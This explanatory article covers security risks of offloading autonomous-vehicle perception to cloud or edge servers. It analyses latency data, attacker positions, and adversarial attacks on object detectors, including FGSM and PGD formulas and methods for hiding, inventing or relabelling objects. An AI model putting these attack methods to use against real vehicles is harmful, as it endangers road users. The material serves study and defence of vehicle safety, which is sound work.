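# Adversarial Attacks on Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Vehicles and the Security of the Internet of Vehicles

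## How a car uses remote servers, and where an attacker can stand

An autonomous vehicle uses software to do some or all of the driving. It carries cameras and other sensors, computers that interpret their data, and usually a mobile data connection. The connection makes it part of the Internet of Vehicles (IoV), the network that links vehicles to one another, to roadside equipment, to apps and to remote servers. A remote server does computation for the vehicle, either in a distant data centre (the cloud) or near the road (the edge). Offloading means running part of the vehicle's computation on such a server instead of on board.

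When a car sends its camera images to a remote server and waits for an answer, two kinds of attack can affect the same driving decision. An attacker can make small changes to images that cause a neural network to misread them, or can forge messages, steal accounts and block connections. The first kind is studied in adversarial machine learning and the second in network security. The possible damage depends on which part of the driving the car offloads.

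### The driving pipeline

Most autonomous vehicles process sensor data in a chain of modules called a pipeline. Schafhalter, Kalra and colleagues (2023) describe the usual order in *Leveraging Cloud Computing to Make Autonomous Vehicles Safer*. The perception module uses camera images and measurements from radar and lidar (which gauges distance with laser pulses) to produce a list of objects. Each entry holds a box around the object, a class such as "pedestrian" or "vehicle", and a confidence score. Entries that score below a set threshold are discarded. A separate localisation module supplies the car's position. The prediction module takes the tracked objects and produces several possible paths for each one that moves, ranked by probability. The planning module uses the most likely of those paths to produce a trajectory for the car, which the control module converts into steering, braking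 and acceleration.

The amount of data falls steeply between the camera and the planner. In the Waymo recordings that Schafhalter, Wei and colleagues (2026) used in *TURBO*, one uncompressed frame from the front camera holds 59 megabits, while the list of objects for a very crowded frame holds about 7.9 kilobits. The later modules work from the list and never receive the image. A pedestrian whom the detector misses is therefore missing from the planner's input, unless another sensor supplies the entry. To cause this, an attacker only has to push the detector's confidence score for the pedestrian just below the threshold.

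Some vehicles don't use the chain. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) defines an end-to-end design as one in which a single model maps sensor inputs directly to control actions. This design produces no intermediate list that anyone could inspect.

In every design, each result has a deadline, after which it is no longer useful to the vehicle. The deadline is tighter for a car swerving on a freeway than for one moving slowly through a crowded street.

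### Why designers move work off the car

The first reason is model size. Larger neural networks detect more, but they need more arithmetic than a car's computer can do in time. *TURBO* gives figures for EfficientDet, a family of object detectors. The smallest has 3.9 million parameters and reaches a mean average precision (a score for how well the detector's boxes match the real objects) of 34.3% on a standard set of test images. The largest has 77 million parameters, reaches 54.4%, and needs about 160 times as many operations per image. It took more than two seconds per image on a chip of the type that Volvo uses in its cars, compared with about a tenth of a second on a data-centre processor.

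Cars cannot simply carry the bigger processor. It shortens the driving range by drawing power, produces heat, and has to survive vibration. The data-centre chip in the *TURBO* tests sold for $30,000 to $40,000 in 2024, about the price of a new Tesla Model 3. Servers are also easier to upgrade, because an operator can replace one at any time. Schafhalter and colleagues noted in 2023 that NVIDIA renewed its flagship car platform about every three years, and that refitting cars already sold would often be infeasible.

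A server can also combine data from several vehicles. In one of the 2023 simulations, a car runs a red light from behind an obstruction. The test car crashed whether its detector ran on board or in the cloud, because its camera could not see the other vehicle until too late. When nearby vehicles shared their positions through the cloud, the test car braked in time. The server can also work out in advance what the car should do if a pedestrian makes an unlikely move, and the car stores this contingency plan. In simulation, this let the car swerve around a person who stepped out ten metres ahead.

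The measured gains are mostly in accuracy on images. *TURBO* raised average accuracy by up to 15.6 percentage points in a replay of recorded drives, and by 4.1 points during a five-minute stretch of good reception on a real drive. *Infrastructure Assisted Cooperative and Distributed Perception Strategies for Connected Vehicles* (Hawlader, 2025) compared a small on-board detector with a very large one in the cloud in a public-road trial in Luxembourg. The small detector had a mean average precision of 0.69 (on a scale from 0 to 1), and the large one 0.89. The on-board computer had a modest graphics card, so purpose-built automotive hardware would probably narrow the gap.

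In exchange, designers lose control over when the answer arrives and, where coverage is poor, whether it arrives at all. They also lose image detail, because a vehicle's sensors can produce more than 8 gigabits per second, far more than a mobile uplink can carry, so the car has to select and compress the data. *TURBO* puts the running cost at about $5.27 an hour for network and server together, and acknowledges that relying on the mobile connection "increases the need for security".

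### Four arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, the car sends sensor data to a server, which returns detections, a plan or driving commands, and the car computes nothing on board to compare them with. In Hawlader's cloud scenario, only the detection stage works this way. The vehicle sends compressed video, and the server decodes it, detects the objects and returns a list of them. Schafhalter and colleagues included a cloud-only detector for comparison in their 2023 simulations. It did worse than the weaker on-board model when responses were slow, for example when a car travelling at 18 metres per second had to wait three seconds for an answer.

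Their own design is remote help with local fallback, which means using the on-board result when no remote result arrives by the deadline. It works as follows:

1. A module sends its input to the server and starts a timer set to the deadline.
2. The car runs its own, smaller model on the same input in parallel.
3. If the local result is ready first, the system holds it while the remote answer is pending.
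4. If the remote answer arrives before the timer runs out, the system passes it on and discards the local one. Otherwise it passes on the local result, and drops the remote answer if it turns up later.

*TURBO* also keeps the on-board model running, and adds a method for choosing which camera streams get the available bandwidth. Both designs protect the car from an unreliable network but not from a hostile one, because the timer checks only whether an answer arrives on time. The 2023 system ranks the remote model above the local one in advance because of its known accuracy, so a false answer that arrives on time replaces a correct local one.

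A split model runs the first layers of a neural network on the vehicle and the remaining layers on a server. The vehicle sends the server a block of numbers, called intermediate features, rather than a picture or a list of objects. Hawlader studied this as a way to use less bandwidth than sending video. Where the network is split determines how much the vehicle must compute and how much it must send. Sending features also affects security, because no person can tell by looking at the numbers that something is wrong with them.

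In the fourth arrangement, remote human assistance, a person helps the vehicle from elsewhere. Motional, a robotaxi company, describes a typical case in which a vehicle meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point, stops, and sends a proposed plan and information about its surroundings to an agent in Las Vegas. The agent approves the plan or suggests another path. The on-board software then rechecks the road and carries out the manoeuvre only if it finds it safe.

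### What runs on public roads

The best public evidence on deployment is a set of letters that seven US operators sent to Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. All seven use remote human assistance, and six said that their staff advise while the on-board system drives. The trucking company Aurora wrote that its software is not designed to allow remote operation (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). May Mobility wrote that its agents have no access to the systems that control steering, speed or braking.

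Tesla is the exception. According to its letter, staff may take direct control as a last resort, when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and may then drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a similar tool, which lets staff prompt a stopped car to move at 2 mph onto the shoulder of a high-speed road. By February 2026 Waymo had never used it outside training, and in November the company suspended freeway driving, as Digital Journal's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026) reported.

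The staffing figures support the claim that people advise the cars rather than drive them. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, too few to drive them all continuously. It is harder to establish how much the advice matters, because all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a comparison of their replies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, rejects the distinction between assistants and drivers and argues that the safety of the car and assistant should be judged together.

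One incident gives that argument some weight. Markey's office cites a finding by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, that a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. No attacker was involved, but the software acted on dangerous advice even though every operator had given assurances that its software would disregard such advice.

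No document comparable to the operators' letters to Markey settles whether any operator offloads computation to remote machines. The letters don't mention remote detectors, but that alone is weak evidence because Markey asked about human helpers. However, the operators also insist that the on-board system handles all real-time driving, and *TURBO* describes running only on the car as "standard today". Probably none of the seven operators needs a remote model to detect objects or steer. The letters cover only the United States, and practice in China or Europe may differ.

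The three machine arrangements are therefore still in research, though some of that research takes place on public roads. Hawlader's trial measured detection quality and delay in Luxembourg traffic. The *TURBO* team drove for two hours on American freeways and neighbourhood streets, keeping their hands on the wheel and not letting the system operate the controls. The 2023 design avoided collisions only in simulation.

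### Adversarial inputs and how to count errors

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, often too small to see, that an attacker chooses in order to make a model err. If x is the original image and δ the change, the model receives x + δ. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change allowed to any one pixel or feature value:

|δᵢ| ≤ ε for every value i.

Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. With a budget of 8, the attacker may change every value in the picture by up to 8. A smaller budget makes the attack harder to notice and usually harder to carry out.

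In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internal parameters and can calculate which changes to the input increase its error fastest. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that knowledge and must either learn from the model's answers or develop the attack on a substitute model and hope it also works on the target. Both are forms of evasion, in which the attacker alters the input without changing the model. Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker plants examples in the training data so that the finished model errs whenever a chosen trigger appears.

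Precision is the share of a detector's reports that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. Suppose a frame contains ten real objects and the detector reports eight, of which six are real and two are phantoms. Its precision is 6 out of 8, or 75%, and its recall is 6 out of 10, or 60%. An attack that hides two of the six found objects lowers recall to 40% and precision to 4 out of 6, or 67%. An attack that adds four phantoms leaves recall at 60% but lowers precision to 6 out of 12, or 50%. The car may fail to brake for a pedestrian when recall is low, and may brake hard for nothing when precision is low.

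Neither number is proof that a vehicle would crash. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues separate model-level attacks, which make a network mispredict, from system-level attacks, which manipulate the vehicle's surroundings so that it breaks a safety or functional requirement. A successful model-level attack often does not cause a system-level failure. They cite earlier work by Wang and colleagues, which found that the main reason was that attack designers had ignored physical facts such as steering rates, acceleration limits and sensor positions. To observe a system-level failure, researchers need a closed-loop test, in which the model's output moves the vehicle and so changes what the camera records next. Such studies are scarce. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues' search returned 9,748 papers, of which 21 met their criteria.

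### Five places to stand

What an attacker can do depends on position as much as on skill.

| Position | Access needed | What the attacker can change |
|---|---|---|
| The scene | Physical presence near the road | What the sensors record: signs, markings, objects, light |
| The vehicle | Control of some on-board software or hardware | Images or features before they leave the car; answers after they arrive |
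| The link | A place on the radio or network path | Delivery and timing of messages; their content as well, if encryption or authentication is missing or broken |
| The server | A stolen account, or control of the machine | The model, its inputs and its answers, for every car that uses it |
| Another participant | A vehicle or roadside unit that the network accepts as a member | Its own reports of positions and objects |

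An attacker who alters the physical scene needs no computer access. A doctored sign works against a remote detector through the same camera that would feed a local one. But distance, angle and weather all alter the pattern before it reaches the model, so the attacker cannot set exact pixel values, and very small perturbations are of little use.

An attacker inside the vehicle's software can set the image's pixel values exactly. Encryption does not help, because the attacker changes the image before the car encrypts it or the server's answer after the car decrypts it. This access is hard to get, though, and an intruder with it may be able to interfere with the driving software directly, in which case offloading adds little to the danger.

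Cryptography largely determines what an attacker on the link can do. Waymo told Markey that it encrypts all traffic between its cars and support systems over a mutually authenticated connection, in which each end proves its identity to the other. May Mobility and Tesla describe similar protection, and Zoox adds a private wireless network. If these measures work as described, an outsider on the link cannot read images or forge answers, but can still delay or block messages.

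An attacker has the widest reach at the server, where one intrusion can affect a whole fleet. A white-box attack is also easiest there, because the server stores the model's parameters. With human assistance, the equivalent of a hacked model is a hijacked operator account or control room. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) warned Waymo that running assistance from other states or countries creates additional security risks. A passage of the letter that appears in MLex's *US Senator Markey probes autonomous vehicle companies about remote operators* (2026) raises the possibility of hostile actors gaining "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles". Judging by the operators' own accounts, this looks overstated. At six of the seven companies, an attacker who captured a control room could send bad advice, which the on-board software would then check. At Tesla, the attacker could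 move cars at walking or jogging pace. The school-bus case is a reason not to rely completely on the software's check.

The last position exists only because vehicles share information. In cooperative perception, vehicles and roadside sensors exchange what they detect to extend what each can detect alone. The messages in Hawlader's trial list each detected object with its class and a confidence level, and the receiving car has no direct way to confirm an object outside the view of its own sensors. An attacker who takes part in the exchange can report a car that does not exist or give a false position for their own vehicle. Over direct radio, the attacker has to be close by; Hawlader found reception reliable to about 150 metres. When the reports pass through a cloud server, as in the 2023 design, this distance limit disappears and the server has to decide which reports to accept.

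## How long a remote answer takes

A remote answer is useful only if it reaches the car before the deadline. In *TURBO*, Schafhalter and colleagues divide the wait into three parts:

total time = execution time + round-trip time + input size / bandwidth

Execution time is how long it takes to prepare the input and run the model. The round-trip time is for a very small message. The last term is the extra time a large input needs to get through the uplink, the connection from the car to the network. Uplink bandwidth is usually given in megabits per second (Mbps). The formula omits the size of the answer because a list of objects is tiny compared with an image.

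Write D for the deadline, E for the execution time, R for the round-trip time, S for the input size and b for the bandwidth. The answer is on time if E + R + S/b ≤ D. Subtracting E and R from both sides leaves S/b ≤ D − E − R, so the least useful bandwidth is

b = S / (D − E − R).

If the car has less bandwidth than this, the answer arrives too late and the bandwidth it used is wasted. Extra bandwidth brings the answer sooner but doesn't make it more accurate. If E and R together use up the whole deadline, no amount of bandwidth is enough.

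In this example, a compressed video frame is 33.3 kilobytes (0.266 megabits), the deadline is 500 ms, and the model runs for 118 ms on the server.

| Round-trip time | Time left for sending | Least useful bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| 68 ms | 314 ms | 0.85 Mbps |
| 336 ms | 46 ms | 5.8 Mbps |
| 382 ms or more | none | no bandwidth is enough |

Compression makes it possible for a remote answer to meet the deadline. A raw 59-megabit frame takes about 0.59 seconds to send at 100 Mbps, so the deadline passes before the server starts processing it.

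A 500 ms deadline is also generous for a detector, because the planner and controller need time too. *TURBO* allows 150 ms for object detection. A model that runs for 118 ms then leaves 32 ms for the network, less than half of a 68 ms round trip.

### What the server saves

The case for offloading depends on how much faster the server runs the same model. In 2023, Schafhalter and colleagues timed several detectors on NVIDIA's Orin, a chip for cars, and on the A100, a data-centre processor. The last column below shows how much of a 500 ms deadline remains after the A100 runs each detector.

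| Detector | Orin | A100 | Time left for the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR-ResNet-50 | 302 ms | 102 ms | 398 ms |
| DETR-ResNet-101 | 408 ms | 118 ms | 382 ms |
| DINO-SWIN-Tiny | 722 ms | 90 ms | 410 ms |
| DINO-SWIN-Large | 1,530 ms | 181 ms | 319 ms |

A remote copy of a model returns an answer sooner than the on-board copy whenever the network delay is shorter than the computing time the server saves. The server saves 290 ms for DETR-ResNet-101 and about 1.3 seconds for the largest model in the table. The largest model cannot meet a 500 ms deadline on the car's chip, however good the software around it.

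*Managing Bandwidth* (2024), a position paper in favour of offloading, makes the same comparison using an H100, the A100's successor. A large EfficientDet model took 1,955 ms on Orin. On the H100 it took 101 ms, plus an estimated 83 ms for the network. That estimate assumes a 12 ms round trip and an uplink of 200 Mbps, which is better than most of the road measurements below. At 78 Mbps, the same calculation gives a total of nearly 300 ms, which is still far quicker than running the model in the car but almost double the paper's deadline of 150 ms.

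The newest driving models can take too long to run on the server, even before any network delay. In *Can the Cloud Drive?*, Parsa, Han and Choi (2026) estimate that Alpamayo, an NVIDIA model that takes in camera images, reasons in words and outputs a trajectory, needs about 153 ms per decision on a 2025 data-centre processor. The processor spends about 114 ms of that reading the model's parameters from memory, which it must do again for each piece of output. Such a model would miss a 100 ms deadline even with no network delay. Parsa, Han and Choi expect hardware to be fast enough to meet the deadline around 2027, or sooner if developers store the parameters at lower precision.

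### What moving cars have measured

Schafhalter and colleagues tested a real connection for their 2023 paper by driving through San Francisco with a laptop on Verizon's 5G network. To imitate high-definition video, the laptop sent 33.3 KB messages to a Google server 30 times a second and timed the short replies. The right-hand column shows how far a car travels in that time at 20 metres per second (72 km/h).

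| Share of replies that arrived within this time | Delay | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 68 ms | 1.4 m |
| 90% | 336 ms | 6.7 m |
| 99% | 3,027 ms | 61 m |

Each message carried a frame's worth of data, so these delays include the time for sending it. The worked example above therefore counts the sending time twice and somewhat overstates the bandwidth needed. Adding only the 118 ms of execution time to the measured delays gives 186 ms for the median reply and 454 ms for the 90th percentile, both within a 500 ms deadline. Between 1% and 10% of answers would have been late. The laptop also paused to clear its backlog whenever more than 30 messages had queued, so the figures omit some of the delay that a continuous video stream would build up.

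That was one drive on one network, several years ago. *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* (Fezeu, Carpenter and colleagues, 2025) reports much more data, from about 70 drives of a research car around city loops in Minneapolis over six months. The study was about remote driving by people, but the upload is the same. On T-Mobile's network, a lightly compressed frame from the front camera took a median of 73.5 ms to reach the server, one way. Almost 9% of frames took more than half a second.

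With stronger video compression, the share of frames that took more than 100 ms between camera and decoded picture fell from 29.2% to about 0.5%. It rose to 13% when the car sent three cameras' views at once over the same streaming system. Lidar data took far longer, with the median sweep arriving after two seconds even when the team had thinned out the data.

Late frames also come in clusters. When a moving car switches base stations, the delay rises, by 86% on average in these tests. Sometimes the phone switched back and forth within seconds, and frames queued up behind one another. In one such case the delay rose from 0.1 seconds to 4 seconds, and periods of long delay could last more than half a minute. Even if only a small percentage of frames are late, a car can therefore travel several hundred metres without a useful remote answer.

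*Directives for Function Offloading in 5G Networks* (Dettinger, Weiß and colleagues, 2025) reports tests with a car on an 8.8 km route in southern Germany. Deutsche Telekom reserved at least 100 Mbps for the car, a guarantee that ordinary customers lack. At that rate, an average test image of 223 KB should take about 18 ms to send. The median transfer took 150 to 170 ms to a server in Frankfurt and 240 to 310 ms to one in Mannheim, although Mannheim was nearer. The paper attributes the difference to Frankfurt's better network connections. Image size therefore did not cause most of the delay, and extra bandwidth would not have removed it.

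They conclude that for real-time functions "cloud offloading is definitely not suitable". Part of their evidence is weak, because their servers had no graphics processors and took 150 to 250 ms to run a small detector that suitable hardware would run much faster. The transfer times don't depend on the server hardware, though, and would alone use up *TURBO*'s 150 ms.

*A Semantic Communication Approach to Fiducial Marker Processing in 5G-Enabled Edge SLAM* (2026) reports that round trips on a 5G testbed took a fixed delay of about 40 ms plus 0.18 ms per kilobyte, which matches the form of the formula. Messages smaller than about 32 KB were no faster, so further compressing a frame already reduced to 33 KB would save almost no time on this testbed. Allocating more uplink capacity cut the delay per kilobyte by two thirds but left the fixed delay unchanged.

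The formula leaves out the time the camera takes to deliver an image and the time the car takes to act on a command, both of which add to the delay when a person drives remotely. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) reports a median of 516 ms for the whole loop over 4G, with the car parked. The local 5G network, which shared its core equipment with 4G, was generally only 10 to 20 ms faster.

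### Running both models at once

Because some replies arrive much later than most, Schafhalter and colleagues designed their 2023 system around speculative execution, starting work whose result the car may never use. For each frame, a small function written by the developer decides whether to send the frame to the server and how long to wait for a reply. The system then checks its outgoing queue and doesn't send the frame if the network has fallen too far behind.

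While the car waits for a remote answer, it runs its own model and holds that result in case a remote one arrives by the deadline. It can also query several remote models at once and rank them by accuracy. At the deadline, the system outputs the highest-ranked answer it has.

For example, suppose a car faces the San Francisco delays and a 500 ms deadline. It runs DETR-ResNet-50 on board, which takes 302 ms, and the server runs DETR-ResNet-101.

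| Network delay | Remote answer ready | Result passed on | Source of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 ms | 186 ms | 186 ms | server |
| 336 ms | 454 ms | 454 ms | server |
| 3,027 ms | 3,145 ms | 500 ms | car |

Without a server, the car would have had its own result at 302 ms in all three cases. With one, it gets a better answer sooner in the first case, a better answer 152 ms later in the second, and the same local answer 198 ms later in the third, by which time a car at 20 metres per second has travelled another four metres. The paper's claim that cloud execution "strictly improves safety" is true of accuracy, provided the remote model is better on the frame in question, but not of timing. An attacker who can slow the connection can cause these delays.

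A designer can avoid this delay by setting the deadline close to when the local result is ready. *TURBO* nearly does this. Its on-board detector takes about 136 ms and its deadline is 150 ms, so a failed request delays the car by about 14 ms. But a tight deadline makes more remote answers useless. In the example above, a 302 ms deadline would rule out the 454 ms answer.

The evidence that the 2023 design prevents crashes comes from CARLA, a driving simulator. In the main scenario, the car approaches a traffic jam on a two-lane road and must stop behind a stationary motorcycle, with oncoming vehicles in the other lane. The simulated planner brakes once the detector has found the obstacle in three consecutive frames. The team varied the car's speed from 11 to 24 metres per second and the server's response time from half a second to three seconds. At higher speeds, such as 22 metres per second,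 the car needed quick access to the better remote detector to avoid a collision. The cloud-only version lost that advantage when the server was slow.

Another comparison isolates the effect of time by using the same detector, DETR-ResNet-101, in both cases. A car that ran it on board hit the motorcycle, while a car that used it remotely, at the median network delay, stopped. The on-board version was 222 ms slower, as the formula predicts (408 − (118 + 68) = 222). A car moving at 22 metres per second travels nearly five metres in that time.

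These were closed-loop tests, so a late detection led to late braking. But they covered only a few scenarios, which the designers had picked to demonstrate the benefits, and the main series used one response time after another rather than replaying the bursts of delay that occur on real drives. The tests show that the mechanism can prevent a crash, but not how often it would.

### Dividing bandwidth among cameras

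A car with several cameras rarely has enough uplink bandwidth for all of them, and splitting it equally can waste it. *Managing Bandwidth* calculates that a mid-sized EfficientDet model needs 19 Mbps to meet its deadline. If two cameras share 25 Mbps equally, each gets 12.5 Mbps and neither can use the better model. Giving one camera 19 Mbps lets it use that model, while the other relies on its on-board detector.

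TURBO turns this into an optimisation problem. Each camera has a list of options that combine a remote model with a level of compression, plus the on-board model, which needs no bandwidth. Schafhalter and colleagues measured the accuracy a of each option in advance and calculated its least useful bandwidth b from the formula. The software then picks one option per camera so as to

maximise the sum of a, subject to the sum of b ≤ B,

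where B is the bandwidth available at that moment. It repeats the choice every half second, and solving the problem takes about 14 ms. A separate motion-prediction task competes for bandwidth in the same way.

In the replay that produced the 15.6-point gain, the team used recordings from five cameras and assumed a steady round-trip time of 20 ms. At 150 Mbps, the gain was up to ten points. When the cameras shared the link equally and sent uncompressed images, none benefited until bandwidth passed 2,000 Mbps.

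The headline number is an average over six equally weighted tasks, although a missed pedestrian in front matters more than one behind. Moving motion prediction to the server alone accounts for about three points, because its accuracy rises from 22% to 40% and its input is less than 1% of the size of a raw frame. The replay was not a closed-loop test, so it cannot show whether the car would have driven better.

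Conditions were much worse in the road test. Even the fastest 5% of round trips took around 60 ms, and the slowest took hundreds of milliseconds. Bandwidth ranged from 0.8 Mbps at the 5th percentile to 56 Mbps at the 95th. The nearest available server was 600 miles away, and the team suspected that its own antenna was also part of the problem. In the five minutes of good reception that gave the 4.1-point gain, 88% of requests succeeded. The left camera used a better model 86% of the time and the front camera 76%. The right camera never used one, because the software estimated that this camera would gain the least.

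In one request that the team traced in detail, the round trip took 58.9 ms and uploading a 19 KB image took only 5.6 ms. The difference between the assumed 20 ms and the real 60 ms probably explains much of the difference between the replay and road results. When reception was poor, the car used only its local results, as intended, so the server contributed nothing during those stretches.

### Sending features instead of pictures

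Splitting a model between the car and a server can also reduce the amount of data sent. *Bandwidth-adaptive Cloud-Assisted 360-Degree 3D Perception for Autonomous Vehicles* (Hawlader, Meireles and colleagues, 2026) splits BEVFormer, a network that merges six camera views into one overhead map of surrounding objects. The car runs the first one to five layers, trims extreme values from the resulting features, compresses them and sends them to the server. With one layer on the car and 32 bits per number, trimming and compression reduced the data rate from 520 to 10.5 Mbps at ten frames a second.

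They measured delays on public roads in Luxembourg, against a target of 100 ms. They measured accuracy on a standard set of recorded scenes, using a score from 0 to 1.

| Layers on the car | Bits per number | Total delay | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8 | 199 ms | 0.51 |
| 1 | 32 | 129 ms | 0.52 |
| 1 | 16 | 109 ms | 0.51 |
| 2 | 16 | 85 ms | 0.49 |
| 5 | 8 | 62 ms | 0.43 |

Splitting the model made it 72% faster on average than running it on board, at equal precision. The settings that met the target reduced accuracy somewhat, and the fastest reduced it a lot. Accuracy fell as more layers ran on the car, probably because trimming does more damage to features the network has already condensed.

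The best setting depends on the connection, so Hawlader and colleagues added an algorithm that changes the setting while the car drives. Before each frame, it estimates the bandwidth, predicts the total delay of the settings and picks the most accurate one that meets the delay limit. In a replay of 654 seconds of bandwidth measurements from a car in Porto, with a limit of 100 ms, the algorithm came within 5% of the accuracy of the best fixed setting. It was about 15% more accurate than the fastest fixed setting and missed the limit no more often.

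That result is probably optimistic. With the full bandwidth available, the algorithm chose the two most accurate settings for nearly 70% of frames, but on the road in Luxembourg those settings took 129 and 109 ms, both over the limit. The replay calculated upload time as size divided by bandwidth and left out the radio link's fixed delay, about 40 ms per round trip on the 5G testbed. It also assumed a reliable bandwidth estimate, which is hard to get just before the vehicle changes base station.

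The algorithm has no local fallback either. If no setting meets the time limit, it picks the fastest one, even though the answer will be late. If the connection fails completely, the car has only the features from a few layers of a neural network, and no list of objects.

### Whether a car can depend on the network

Sceptics object that a safety-critical system needs a guarantee that every deadline will be met, and that a public mobile network can't give one. They don't dispute the median delays. *Managing Bandwidth* concedes that their scepticism is "well-founded".

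Parsa and colleagues count a remote service as feasible only if it is late for no more than one decision in 100,000. At ten decisions a second, that allows one late answer in just under three hours of driving. In San Francisco, one reply in a hundred took more than three seconds, which is a thousand times the permitted rate of late answers.

Answers would take longer with more users. Parsa and colleagues modelled New York City, where cars in the same area share a base station's capacity. As cars join, the delay of the slowest answers stays almost flat until the station nears its limit, then rises sharply. In their model, ordinary 5G could support feature uploads from automated cars making up about 9% of the city's registered vehicles, but raw sensor uploads from only about 2%. These shares may be too high, because their assumptions add up to roughly 10 ms of network delay on an uncrowded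 5G station, and the delays measured on the drives in Minneapolis and Germany were several times longer.

The designers reply that the car never needs the remote answer. In *Managing Bandwidth*, the on-board software is already safe enough to drive, and the car uses the network only to improve on it when conditions allow. Parsa and colleagues reach a similar position by separating immediate control, which has 100 ms, from slower planning, which can have 300 ms as long as an on-board controller can always act within the first 100. They also want regulators to require a fallback on every car that depends on the cloud.

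This reply is convincing for a car that drives the same way whether or not it is connected. It fails if the operator uses the remote model to justify higher speeds or harder routes, because the on-board model then has to deal with situations it was never good enough to handle alone.

Cost creates a similar temptation. Parsa and colleagues estimate that the hardware for running the largest models on board costs up to $8,500 per vehicle per year, and most private cars are parked for about 95% of the day. Sharing servers looks much cheaper, but their comparison for the slower planning tier leaves out the price of the on-board fallback that the tier requires. An operator who offloads to save money therefore has a reason to make the on-board computer as small as possible, even though the designers' answer to the sceptics depends on it.

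## Altered images that mislead the remote detector

Even when the remote detector answers on time, its answer is dangerous if someone has altered the image or the scene in front of the camera. Most evidence on such attacks comes from ordinary photographs rather than driving. Of the 237 papers reviewed in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, 158 dealt with computer vision in general and only 79 with autonomous systems.

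### How tiny changes add up

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a quick way to calculate the perturbation for a white-box attack. Al Islam and El-Wakeel (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems*, used it against YOLOv8, a fast object detector that they ran on a server steering a small robot car. The formula is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

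Here x is the image, y the correct answer and θ the model's parameters. J is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's output is. Developers train a model by adjusting θ to lower the loss, whereas the attacker keeps θ fixed and adjusts x to raise it. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows how fast the loss rises or falls as each colour value in the image increases. The sign function keeps only the direction, so each value moves up or down by ε.

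This works because an image contains so many values. Suppose a model computes its confidence that it sees a pedestrian as a weighted sum, s = w·x, with colour values on a scale from 0 to 1. To lower the score, the attacker subtracts ε·sign(w) from the image, which gives

w·(x − ε·sign(w)) = w·x − ε·Σ|wᵢ|.

An image of 640 × 640 pixels with three colours has 1,228,800 values. If the mean size of a weight is 0.00001 and ε is 0.04, the score falls by

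0.04 × 1,228,800 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.49.

Confidence drops from 0.90 to 0.41, although no colour value changes by more than 4% of its range. If the weights were all the same size, random noise of the same strength would typically shift the score by only about 0.0004, because its positive and negative changes mostly cancel. Real detectors are not linear, but Al Islam and El-Wakeel say FGSM works because deep networks are close enough to linear for small changes to add up in this way.

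Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the calculation in smaller steps:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xᵗ, y))).

The step size is α, and the projection Π keeps each value within ε of the original. With α = 0.01 and ε = 0.04, a colour value of 0.50 can rise to 0.54 in four steps. A fifth step would take it to 0.55, but the projection returns it to 0.54. The attacker recalculates the gradient after every step, so PGD can adjust the direction of the change, whereas FGSM relies on a single estimate. In the robot-car tests, FGSM lowered the detector's recall from 0.68 to 0.46, and ten steps of PGD lowered it to 0.15.

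Al Islam and El-Wakeel treat this budget of 0.04 as equal to 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, but 8/255 is 0.031. A budget of 0.04 allows changes of about 10, so the attack may have been slightly stronger than stated.

### Hiding, inventing and relabelling objects

A classifier assigns one label to a whole image, and an attack on it succeeds when that label changes. An attacker can target more outputs in a detector, which proposes many candidate boxes, each with a position, a score for whether it contains an object, and a probability for each class. The detector then drops the low-scoring boxes and keeps only the highest-scoring box among those that overlap heavily. To hide a pedestrian, an attacker has to suppress every high-scoring box around that person, or the detector will keep the next-best one.

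Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, built three attacks from the same repeated procedure by changing its goal:

- To hide objects, the attacker changes the image until the detector's output matches that for an empty scene.
- To invent objects, the attacker pushes the output as far as possible from the detector's original answer, which fills the picture with false boxes.
- To relabel objects, the attacker keeps the boxes but steers each towards a wrong class. In one example, a stop sign became an umbrella.

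The attacks were tested on a standard set of photographs, with ε = 0.031 and ten steps. The table gives the mean average precision of two detectors, in percent.

| Detector | No attack | Hiding | Inventing | Relabelling (least likely class) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 83.4 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| SSD512 | 79.8 | 9.9 | 8.3 | 0.8 |

The three attacks would probably affect a car differently, even though their scores are similar. If the detector labels a pedestrian as a bus, the planner may still avoid the pedestrian because the bounding box is in the right place, but if it labels a stop sign as an umbrella, the car may not stop.

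### Keeping pace with video

The hiding attack took 0.37 seconds per image on a desktop graphics card. A camera recording 30 frames a second captures about 11 frames in that time, so an attacker who computes the alteration from scratch for every frame cannot keep up.

A universal perturbation avoids this by using one fixed pattern for every image. Chow and colleagues trained theirs on 12,800 images. For one version of YOLOv3, training took eight hours and applying the pattern to a new image took 0.00136 seconds. The pattern was weaker than a tailored perturbation, lowering the scores in the table to 14.2% for YOLOv3 and 46.2% for SSD512. Chow and colleagues call this a black-box attack because applying the pattern requires no knowledge of the model. But training used the target detector's gradients, so the attack was black-box only when they tried the pattern on a different detector.

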